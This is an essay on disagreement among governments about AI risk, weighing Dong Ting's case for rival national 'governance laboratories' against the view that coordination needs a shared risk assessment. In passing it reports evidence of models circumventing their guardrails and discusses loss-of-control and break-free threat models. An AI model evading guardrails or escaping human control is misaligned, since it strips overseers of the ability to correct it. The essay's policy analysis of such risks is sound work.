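# Disagreement over AI risk between states: can a shared international consensus replace it, and is it a failure of global governance?

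## What governments disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of harm that artificial intelligence causes or helps people to cause, such as cyberattacks, biased decisions about jobs or medical care, engineered pathogens, or the loss of human control over AI systems. Each government has its own risk narrative, an account of what the main danger is, who causes it and who should deal with it. Their attempts to agree on a single narrative have had limited success. It is unclear whether states could replace these narratives with a shared consensus, and whether they have failed if they don't. Some writers, including Dong Ting, regard the differences as a normal part of governing a new technology. Others doubt that states can coordinate (adjust their actions in response to one another) before they assess the danger in the same way.

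The question matters because most of these harms can cross borders. A company trains a model in one country, and people anywhere may use or misuse it. The United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings are summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most governments therefore live with decisions that others make. Even the United States cannot contain a danger alone. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic and the US government tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. Experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would shortly.

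No authority can impose a common rule on states. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, a summary of a February 2026 meeting on AI governance, Tewari and Hickok (2026) note that there is no comprehensive treaty on AI safety, no binding enforcement, and no independent international institution that can check whether governments and companies keep their promises.

### Kinds of disagreement, kinds of consensus

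Some disagreements concern facts and probabilities. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where delegates discussed "rogue AI", systems that act outside their developers' control. They judged the systems of the day "relatively easily controlled", according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In a July 2026 interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI governance, called loss of control the most concerning risk and said that it had already begun to emerge. Evidence could in principle settle a dispute of this kind, and three years of experience with newer models has probably settled part of it.

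Evidence is less able to settle disagreements about which harms matter most. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was objecting to how harms were prioritised, not to anyone's estimate of the risk from rogue AI.

Governments also disagree about who is responsible for causing a danger and for dealing with it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that US officials rely on company boards and outside auditors because they believe securities law makes those checks comparable in force to government oversight. Participants at the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe thought a few companies already had too much power, including the power to define acceptable risk. Finally, governments that agree on all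 of this can still disagree about what to do. For example, one may prefer a voluntary arrangement with developers while another wants a certificate before sale.

Consensus, or broad agreement, can be about similar things, though these don't exactly match the kinds of disagreement. States can agree on evidence (what researchers know and don't know about a danger), on priorities, on measures, or on danger thresholds, the points at which a system or a use of it becomes too dangerous to allow. A threshold depends on both facts and values, since two governments may accept the same probability of disaster but set different thresholds. States mostly settle responsibility when they write measures, because a rule has to specify who must obey it.

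Governments can reach one kind of agreement without reaching the others. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in its first report because, they said, doing so would politicise the evidence. A government could therefore accept every finding in such a report without committing itself to anything.

### What would count as a failure

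Disagreement over AI risk might be a failure of global governance in three senses. The most obvious is that states fail to prevent a harm they could have stopped because they cannot agree. The second is a failure of process, where governments set up a forum to produce agreement and it produces none. The third is exclusion, where a few states decide among themselves how to describe the danger and leave out the concerns of the rest.

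Either can happen without the other. A handful of powerful states might prevent a catastrophe while ignoring everybody else, and a forum open to every country might adopt a text that prevents nothing. Bletchley's record is mixed even on exclusion alone. Britain invited China, Kenya, Nigeria and six other countries that had no seat in the main existing groups of advanced economies discussing AI. But the organisers kept the agenda on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most of the civil society organisations in town, many of them worried about bias and jobs, were not invited, so they met separately at the British Library.

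Anyone who calls this disagreement a failure of global governance therefore needs to say in what sense it is one. If states disagree about priorities for decades but their separate rules happen to prevent the harm, they have not obviously failed at anything.

### How governments describe the danger

Governments use similar official vocabularies, which makes their narratives harder to compare. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms tend to occur within fifteen words of one another in European Union, United States and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same words but govern different things.

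That is a strong conclusion to draw from word neighbours, which show how officials draft documents rather than what ministers believe. The American sample also includes Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. But a more modest version holds up well: when three governments sign a statement about "safety", their signatures alone do not show that they agree on priorities.

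**The United States.** The second Trump administration began by presenting the main danger as losing a race, chiefly to China, and regulation as the most likely cause of losing. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI. In the AI Action Plan that followed in July, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (archived in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also told the federal standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, a change of priorities less than two years after Harris's speech. The aims listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page include countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

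The White House's AI Action Plan acknowledged the risks of AI but ranked them below speed. Its drafters conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed a passage warning that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks".

By June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, had acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other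 trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It sets a kind of danger threshold, but only for cyber capabilities, and it would be an awkward basis for an international threshold because the tests are classified.

Klare reads the June order, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses that followed within days, as a turn towards caution. He attributes it to evidence of models circumventing their guardrails, alarm over Mythos, and a quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to bar the Pentagon from using its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* presents the same order as proof that those who want to speed up AI are still in charge, and as out of step with most of the country. The two readings are compatible, because the administration changed how it described the danger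 a good deal but changed very little of what it demanded from companies.

The new description has not been steady either. Trump signed the June order less than two weeks after postponing a similar one over concern that it could weaken America's technological edge (O'Brien, 2026). In September he claimed to be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). An order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" followed two weeks later, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".

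In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's subjects: the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological threats and other uses of AI that can serve peaceful or hostile ends, and "model control and accountability". The last is close to what Bletchley's delegates called rogue AI. The task force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

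Part of the explanation is that several factions are shaping the American narrative at once. Curi describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraging some oversight behind the scenes, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition among developers. Michael is also one of the task force's leaders and is responsible for building its incident-reporting system. Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. That may be true, but agreement on winning leaves open what the government thinks could go wrong on the way.

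**The European Union.** European law treats the danger more like that of a defective product. The EU's AI Act has a legal category called "high-risk", which Guo and Zhang found to be the best-connected term in their European texts and closely tied to fundamental rights. They describe it as a trigger, because once a system falls into the category, its maker must put it through a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Responsibility falls on the company that puts the system on the market. The concern is harm to people's health or rights, and rivalry between states is hardly part of it.

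The EU has since changed its timetable for regulating AI more than its description of the risks. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. At a UN meeting in Geneva that July, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Europeans did not all share that emphasis. France, as host of the G7 summit in June, had invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with national leaders, consistent with what Tanner and colleagues call a French strategy of placing market leaders alongside state power. Days later the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths.

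The key term in Chinese policy, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang found it at the centre of their Chinese texts, alongside words for stability, testing, and the filing of models with the authorities. In domestic policy, then, much of the danger is that AI-generated content might harm social order, and the state holds the companies that provide AI services responsible for it.

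Chinese officials emphasise different concerns when they address foreign audiences. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), a sympathetic summary by two Russian academics in the state-owned *China Daily*, says that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan treats AI as a global public good and seeks to balance development with security. The most prominent danger in their account is that only America's allies will be able to use advanced AI. China's domestic "AI+" guideline suggests how strongly the government favours development. It sets a target for new AI devices and agents of about 70% penetration in key areas of government, industry and daily life by 2027, and over 90% by 2030.

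Xue's worries differ somewhat from both accounts. Besides ranking loss of control first, Xue said that a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers is a stage "that must be avoided". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published the interview, so the view is evidently permissible, but it is a scholar's view and not an official statement. Outsiders disagree about how far the government shares it. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only if they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. Participants also noted that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while state policy remains focused on the adoption and diffusion of AI.

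Xue attributes the Chinese public's greater optimism about AI to history. Europe and America lived through the painful early stages of past industrial revolutions, whereas the technologies reached China only once they were mature. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

For the governments of many lower-income countries, the first danger is being left out. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it is only indirect evidence about the poor ones. But it fits what Tewari and Hickok heard in February, that small island states are concentrating on basic capacity and infrastructure and that many Pacific countries have no data protection framework.

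At the same meeting, speakers from Brazil and India, by contrast, rejected the idea that safety and innovation conflict, and objected to importing rich countries' safety frameworks unchanged. They cited Brazil's draft AI law and India's policy of favouring safety built into the technical design of systems over compliance checks afterwards. Many participants from the Global South said that safety meant, first of all, dealing with harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. One participant spoke of a "tyranny of small differences", in which everyone accepts the goal of preventing harm but nobody can agree which harms to put first. These conference remarks do not bind any government, but misinformation, which many of these participants wanted to prioritise, is among the topics NIST was to delete under the American plan.

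Governments' accounts of AI risk differ less about facts than about priorities, responsibility and measures. American drafters and a leading Chinese scholar both worry that people do not fully understand or control AI systems. Some of this agreement may come from vagueness, since official texts seldom include numbers that other governments could dispute. Executive Order 14409, for example, does not estimate how likely any harm is.

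### Two games

How much these differences obstruct cooperation depends partly on what each state stands to gain from cooperating. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others do, distinguish two relevant situations. Suppose two states can each either hold back a new AI system for testing or race to release it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state; the other state faces the same numbers.

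| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain the other would hold back would still do better by racing.

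In a coordination game, each party wants to cooperate if the other does. Holding back is now the best reply to a state that holds back (a payoff of 3 against 2), and racing is still the best reply to one that races (1 against 0). If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, the average payoff is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above one half, so two states that both want restraint can still end up racing if each thinks the other will probably race.

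The columns differ in one number, the value of racing alone. A government will set this value low if it expects an untested system to hurt the country that releases it, and high if it expects only to gain a lead over its rival. Two governments with different risk narratives may therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

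## The case for treating disagreement as a normal part of governance

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, thinks two governments that cannot agree on which game they are playing should give up on writing a single common description of the danger. At one conference after another, scientists and officials name the same dangers, call for cooperation and sign declarations, and then their countries go back to competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, the threat doesn't unite them. She answers that countries now compete over the definition of the risk as well.

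### Dong's argument

Dong wrote for newspaper readers and did not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast yield and climate change has measurable indicators. AI has nothing comparable, so nobody can convince everyone that its greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent systems or something else.
2. Where measurement cannot settle the matter, whoever gets a definition accepted gains power over how the technology develops, which companies profit and even the world order.
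3. States, companies and professions therefore promote definitions that suit their own strengths.
4. A single definition, accepted as "scientific consensus", would be a victory for the party that supplied it.
5. A unified framework for governing AI risk is therefore "neither achievable nor necessary".
6. Governments should instead act as "competitive governance laboratories", whose rival models prove their worth in practice. Countries then learn from one another and restrain one another, so competition over definitions is a form of collective learning and not a failure of global governance.

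Researchers can test some of these steps empirically, such as whether AI's dangers are hard to measure and whether parties favour definitions that suit them. Testing whether a successful definition gives its author power would be harder, because the governments and companies whose definitions succeed tend to be powerful already. The claim about victory is an interpretation that Dong implies more than she argues for. It leaves out the possibility that several parties write a definition together, each giving something up. The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions, is at least an attempt at this.

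The claim that consensus is "not achievable" is a forecast, while the claim that it is "not necessary" is a judgement about what governance is for. Someone who mainly fears that a few states will dictate terms to everybody else has good reason to accept that judgement, but someone more worried about a global catastrophe would first want to know whether divided governments could prevent one. Dong presents collective learning as already under way, but gives no example of a government that learned from a rival's rule.

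Her objection is narrower than the slogan suggests. She rejects common priorities and a single comprehensive set of measures, but she does not reject agreement on evidence, and she calls technical research and practical safeguards essential however people define the risk. A government could accept her whole argument and still help write a shared risk assessment, a common statement of what the evidence shows and what is unknown.

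The contrast with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Physicists can measure a bomb's yield, but strategists argued throughout the Cold War about the probability that a government would use one, which nobody can measure. Researchers can also measure some things about AI. According to the UN panel's July 2026 report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Measurement cannot show whether unemployment matters more than discrimination, but it cannot rank the harms from any other technology either.

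### Do the parties define risk as she says?

Dong writes that the United States emphasises "existential risks" from "frontier models", language that presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. This description of Washington was out of date when she published it. Seven months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. The AI Action Plan had also ranked risks below speed.

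Five months after Dong's essay, the White House's science director went further, saying that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Dong has a similar suspicion about talk of existential risk. Kratsios also said that AI governance "must be local" and that the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The Trump administration of early 2026 was closer to Dong's view than her own government was on whether the world needs one framework.

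Later in the year, her description began to fit better. In September, the same month Trump dismissed new guardrails, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported the change in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue with China on "superintelligence" that would cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

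Dong's account of companies is more convincing, although her examples are not the ones that mattered most in Washington. She notes that OpenAI stresses "alignment with human goals", which is both a real technical problem and one of the company's research strengths. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a cruder case. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. These executives were certainly promoting a danger that suited them, but that danger was defeat by China, and it served as an argument against worrying about the existential risks that Dong takes to be the American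 theme.

Dong describes Europe as standing for "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", which extends its experience of regulating data protection. This fits the tone of European policy and much of its law. But the European Commission's *Recital 110*, a passage from the preamble to the AI Act, also lists chemical, biological and nuclear risks and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation. Safety researchers in Silicon Valley would agree with most of that list.

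For China, Dong cites the principle that AI safety is a global public good, which no small group of countries should monopolise. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), however, the "international public good" is AI itself. China's domestic documents differ from both. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies released in the same month as Dong's essay, covers nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that these include terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, falling demand for labour and loss of human control, for which the framework proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". China Daily (2025) reported that the framework also says nobody can rule out future AI systems becoming self-aware and trying to break free.

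Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. It was released at a domestic cybersecurity event, and an earlier version had quickly led to Chinese technical standards. The following week, China took a vaguer initiative about spreading AI through the economy to the UN. If states defined AI risks mainly to compete with each other, one would expect China to have taken the more developed document to the UN.

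The framework also fits poorly with the idea that states define risk to suit their strengths. Chinese developers lead in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the framework warns that defects in such models can spread to everything built on them and that criminals could retrain them. However, it proposes only to assess these risks more thoroughly, which places very little burden on Chinese companies. The US government also acted against an American developer's commercial interests in 2026, when it held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues report that partner countries then wanted reassurance about their access to American models.

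A defender of Dong could explain all of this by saying that Washington is promoting its companies as guardians when it stresses frontier risks and freeing them from rules when it dismisses those risks. But if both positions count as evidence for the same motive, neither could disprove the claim that definitions follow interests, and the claim can't predict what a government will say next. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that interests influence, often strongly, which risks a government talks about. Between February 2025 and November 2026, though, American interests in AI changed much less than Washington's description of its dangers. New evidence about what the models could do and quarrels within the administration probably explain more of that change in description.

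Chinese leaders say they want the consensus that Dong calls unnecessary. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that balancing development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", as SpaceDaily reported. A year later Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked other countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far, which reads like a complaint about American export controls. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute worried about loss of control, treats such statements as signs of willingness to coordinate. A leader can call for consensus in a speech while hoping to set its terms, which is Dong's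 point. Still, the speeches show that her conclusion is a scholar's view rather than the Chinese government's position.

### What it adds to call risk "constructed"

Dong cites no earlier theory, but social scientists have asked for more than forty years why people fear some dangers and ignore others. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky began from the fact that nobody can attend to every danger at once. In one of their examples, the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mostly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they linked to wrongdoing, often by powerful men. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that every community, including modern ones, focuses on certain dangers partly because doing so supports its way of life and helps it decide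 whom to blame.

Douglas and Wildavsky also distinguished knowledge about the future from consent about which future people want. If a society has both, risk is a technical problem and experts can calculate the answer. If it has consent but lacks knowledge, it needs more research. If it has knowledge but lacks consent, people have to settle the matter by debate or coercion. For a society that lacks both, Douglas and Wildavsky put a question mark in place of a solution. AI policy is mostly in that position, and Dong's essay in effect proposes a solution.

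The German sociologist Ulrich Beck added power to the theory. In *Risk Society* (1986), he pointed out that people can't see or taste many modern hazards, such as radiation or traces of pesticide. They depend on instruments and experts to learn that a hazard exists, so the people who control the instruments have power over the rest. Beck later used the term "relations of definition" for the rules about who has to prove harm, what counts as proof, and who pays. Executive Order 14409 is a good example. Its threshold rests on classified tests, and the White House tells officials to share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A government in Nairobi or Brussels has no say in that threshold and can't check it.

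Beck supports Dong's claim about power better than anything in her own essay does, but he drew a different political lesson. He expected modern hazards to push states towards common action, because these hazards cross borders and eventually reach the people who profit from them.

Countries with the same information can also reach different conclusions for reasons other than self-interest. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, compared how the United States, Britain and Germany regulated biotechnology. American regulators concentrated on whether each finished product was safe, while British ones thought the process of genetic modification itself needed watching. Jasanoff traced such differences to national habits of testing public claims, such as whom people trust as an expert and what sort of demonstration satisfies them. If she is right,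 a government may define AI risk in its own way without any strategic motive. The disagreement would then be less calculated than Dong suggests, though probably no easier to remove.

None of these writers thought the dangers were imaginary, and neither does Dong. "AI risk is constructed" could mean that people choose which real dangers to stress. It could also mean that a definition, once officials adopt it, affects what they measure and prohibit, and so changes the technology. Dong seems to believe both, since she writes that "defining the problem creates causality". She rejects the more radical reading that no danger exists apart from its description: "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality".

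The remaining argument doesn't show that consensus is out of reach. If Washington, Brussels and Beijing each pick a few items from a long list of real dangers, someone can combine their choices into one list. The European code and the Chinese framework already overlap on weapons and loss of control, and the American order and the European code both cover cyber operations. The power of definitions is a good reason to care who drafts a common one, and perhaps to insist on many drafters, but it doesn't mean they would fail. Selective descriptions can also be wrong. If a minister says that no model can find serious flaws in software, a test could refute the claim, whatever the minister's motives. Dong (2026) accepts this in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* when she calls for replicable tests by third parties.

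Climate change, which Dong uses as a contrast, provides a better argument for "not achievable". In *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009), Mike Hulme, a British climate scientist, accepted that people are warming the planet and asked why agreement on this had not produced agreement on what to do. He found that people differed over how much the future counts, which risks they would tolerate, what they wanted from economic development and whom they trusted to govern. Better climate models would not remove those differences.

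Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research can deepen a dispute. Nature is so complicated that different disciplines can produce sound findings that favour different sides. Plant geneticists and ecologists studied different parts of the problem of genetically modified crops and tended to reach different views of the danger, though neither group was doing bad science. Sarewitz concluded that politics has to deal with the conflict of values first, and that science is more useful afterwards.

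*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a similar mixture among people who work on AI. Those who focus on present harms such as bias and those who fear losing control of future systems disagree partly about how likely it is that anyone will soon build agents that people cannot control. They also differ in values. The first group gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens, while the second tries to protect the largest number of people, including future generations. Both groups nevertheless want regulation and support many of the same proposals.

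Hulme and Sarewitz strengthen Dong's case because it no longer depends on AI being uniquely hard to measure. But they also limit it, because the disagreement Hulme describes was about priorities and measures, and it persisted alongside broad agreement on the evidence. There is therefore good reason to doubt that governments will ever rank AI's dangers in the same order, but it is more plausible that they could agree on what researchers know.

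### Rival rules as experiments

Consensus on priorities may be necessary even if it is unattainable. Dong responds that rival models of governance will teach governments what works. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a similar argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single American state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Dong doesn't mention the condition that an experiment should not put others at risk.

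Polycentric governance is governance by many centres of authority that act independently and adjust to one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did more than anyone to support this idea with evidence. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the city's large one, using similar neighbourhoods. Residents served by the small departments generally reported equal or better service. Later work on other cities suggested that the best size depended on the task. Small departments did well at patrolling, but crime laboratories benefited from scale.

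Ostrom applied the idea to the climate in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). She argued that waiting for one global treaty was a mistake, because cities, regions and countries could act, build trust and learn in the meantime. But she also listed what could go wrong, including free riding and "leakage", in which a polluting activity moves to a place with weaker rules. And the police departments she studied all worked under the same state law and the same courts. Dong expects mutual learning and checks and balances to produce "higher-order coordination", but doesn't say what would fill the role of those courts. One speaker at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that the UN could fill it by acting like the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks.

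Governments can learn from having different rules if they can see the results and if a bad rule mostly hurts the country that chose it. They must also be able to undo a mistake after discovering it, and be willing to copy what works, even from a competitor.

The AI Act's "high-risk" category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit, meets some of these conditions well. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that also singled out high-risk systems, evidently borrowing from the Act. Most of the harm would be local, since a biased hiring program in Denver mainly hurts people who apply for jobs there. Legislators can amend a bad rule, though applicants rejected in the meantime can't recover the lost time.

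Opponents in Washington and reformers in Brussels acted before anyone could know whether the high-risk obligations reduced discrimination or what they cost in practice. Europe's obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the date worried companies because standards and technical guidance were still missing. The regulation that postponed the obligations came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. In the United States, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, and members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

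Other governments learned a useful lesson about drafting, which is that it is unwise to set a deadline before the standards exist. But the laboratory model is supposed to show which account of the danger leads to better protection, and the experiment has so far produced no data on that. The governments running it had strong reasons to stop early, and future governments will often have the same reasons.

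Labelling AI-generated content may be a better test. China's labelling standards are now in effect, as are the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. A badly designed label does little harm, and officials can change it within months. Researchers should be able to compare the two systems within a few years, and even a government that dislikes both Beijing and Brussels can learn from the comparison.

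Dong's model has much more trouble with harms that cross borders. Suppose one country lets a company publish an open model that turns out to be very good at attacking hospital computers. The attackers and the patients may live anywhere, and nobody can recall the copies. A country that copies the best policy, even the strictest in the world, is still exposed, because the rule that matters is the one where the developer works.

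Closed models can cause similar trouble. One participant at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe mentioned a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers around the world share models. Researchers at OpenAI had been testing unreleased models. So even a test before release can harm an outsider who never agreed to it.

Countries also learn slowly from rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax rule leaves a country with a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a strict rule reduces the chance to 1%. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither country has suffered a catastrophe after ten years is (0.98 × 0.99)^10, or about 74%. In that case the lax rule looks as safe as the strict one and is probably cheaper. There is also about an 8% chance that only the strict country has a catastrophe, which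 would wrongly suggest that the lax rule is safer. The strict rule halves the annual risk, but a decade of competition between the two rules would usually not reveal this. Game theorists have formally modelled the dangers of acting on mistaken estimates in the meantime.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, nobody can foresee a technology's effects, and by the time they are clear, too many people depend on it for governments to control it easily. *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, by the Shanghai law professor Shen, argues that rivalry between states makes the dilemma worse. Shen agrees with Dong that risk assessments are subjective and that states exploit this, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Export controls, investment screening and data security reviews, which states justify as protection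 against risk, separate countries' markets and distort what regulators learn from one another. Shen therefore wants stronger international law and cross-border networks of technical experts.

The size of this distortion is hard to judge because governments still copy one another. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. A Chinese specialist quoted by China Daily said that Framework 2.0 responds to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI", a phrase that Dong treats as Europe's. Participants at the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the risk categories of international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. These examples are the best evidence for collective learning, including some between rivals.

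In several of these borrowings, governments took their categories at least partly from shared sources, which Dong's model does not predict. California's reporting rules drew on the International AI Safety Report, a joint review by scientists from many countries, and on the state's own study. The AI Act's preamble attributes its list of catastrophic risks to what "international approaches have so far identified". Shared descriptions of the evidence seem to have helped governments learn by giving them terms for comparing their rules.

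Competition may also make people less willing to copy each other. Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting people into opposed camps, which weakened the collective response to climate change and COVID-19. When few people are sorted this way, each side contains "surprising validators", members who share some of the other side's views and can explain them to their own side. There are likely to be fewer such people when governments compete and each has a flagship risk to defend.

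### What a defender can still say

The best reply is that critics compare Dong's laboratories with an ideal consensus, when the real alternative is whatever text powerful states would accept that year. In February 2025 the United States would have contributed Vance's refusal to discuss safety. A worldwide rule on those terms would have spread one government's mistake to every country and left no different policy to compare it with. Disagreement protects against shared error, and this protection is most valuable when knowledge is poor. The Chinese summary accompanying Dong's essay makes this sound like advice for the present stage of the technology, which is easier to defend than a permanent principle.

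A defender could add that laboratories need not wait for a catastrophe, because they can exchange tests and reports of near misses and smaller incidents, which accumulate much faster. This partly answers the objection about rare disasters, if governments report honestly and define incidents the same way.

The reply works best if the defender also accepts some common measures. Dong objects to a comprehensive agreement "superseding all others", which leaves room for narrow ones. Governments could agree on minimum measures for dangers that spread and can't be reversed, and keep their own rules on hiring, labelling and other matters where harm stays within the country and officials can correct mistakes. That would be closer to what Ostrom found in policing, where different tasks suited different scales. But someone has to decide which dangers belong in which group. A country whose companies publish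 open models will be inclined to say that the models' flaws are manageable, and its neighbours may not believe it. To settle that, the governments would need some common view of how far the harm can spread.

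## The case that coordination needs a shared assessment of risk

Many researchers think that AI governance as a whole depends on a shared assessment of risk. After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that effective coordination requires a shared, scientifically rigorous understanding of the risks. They called such understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but granted that it does not guarantee cooperation. In their summary, they more mildly called a shared picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action". The paper's 24 authors did not all endorse every point, so the difference may be an accident of drafting. It still matters, because if shared understanding is only a useful first step, governments could sometimes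 coordinate without it.

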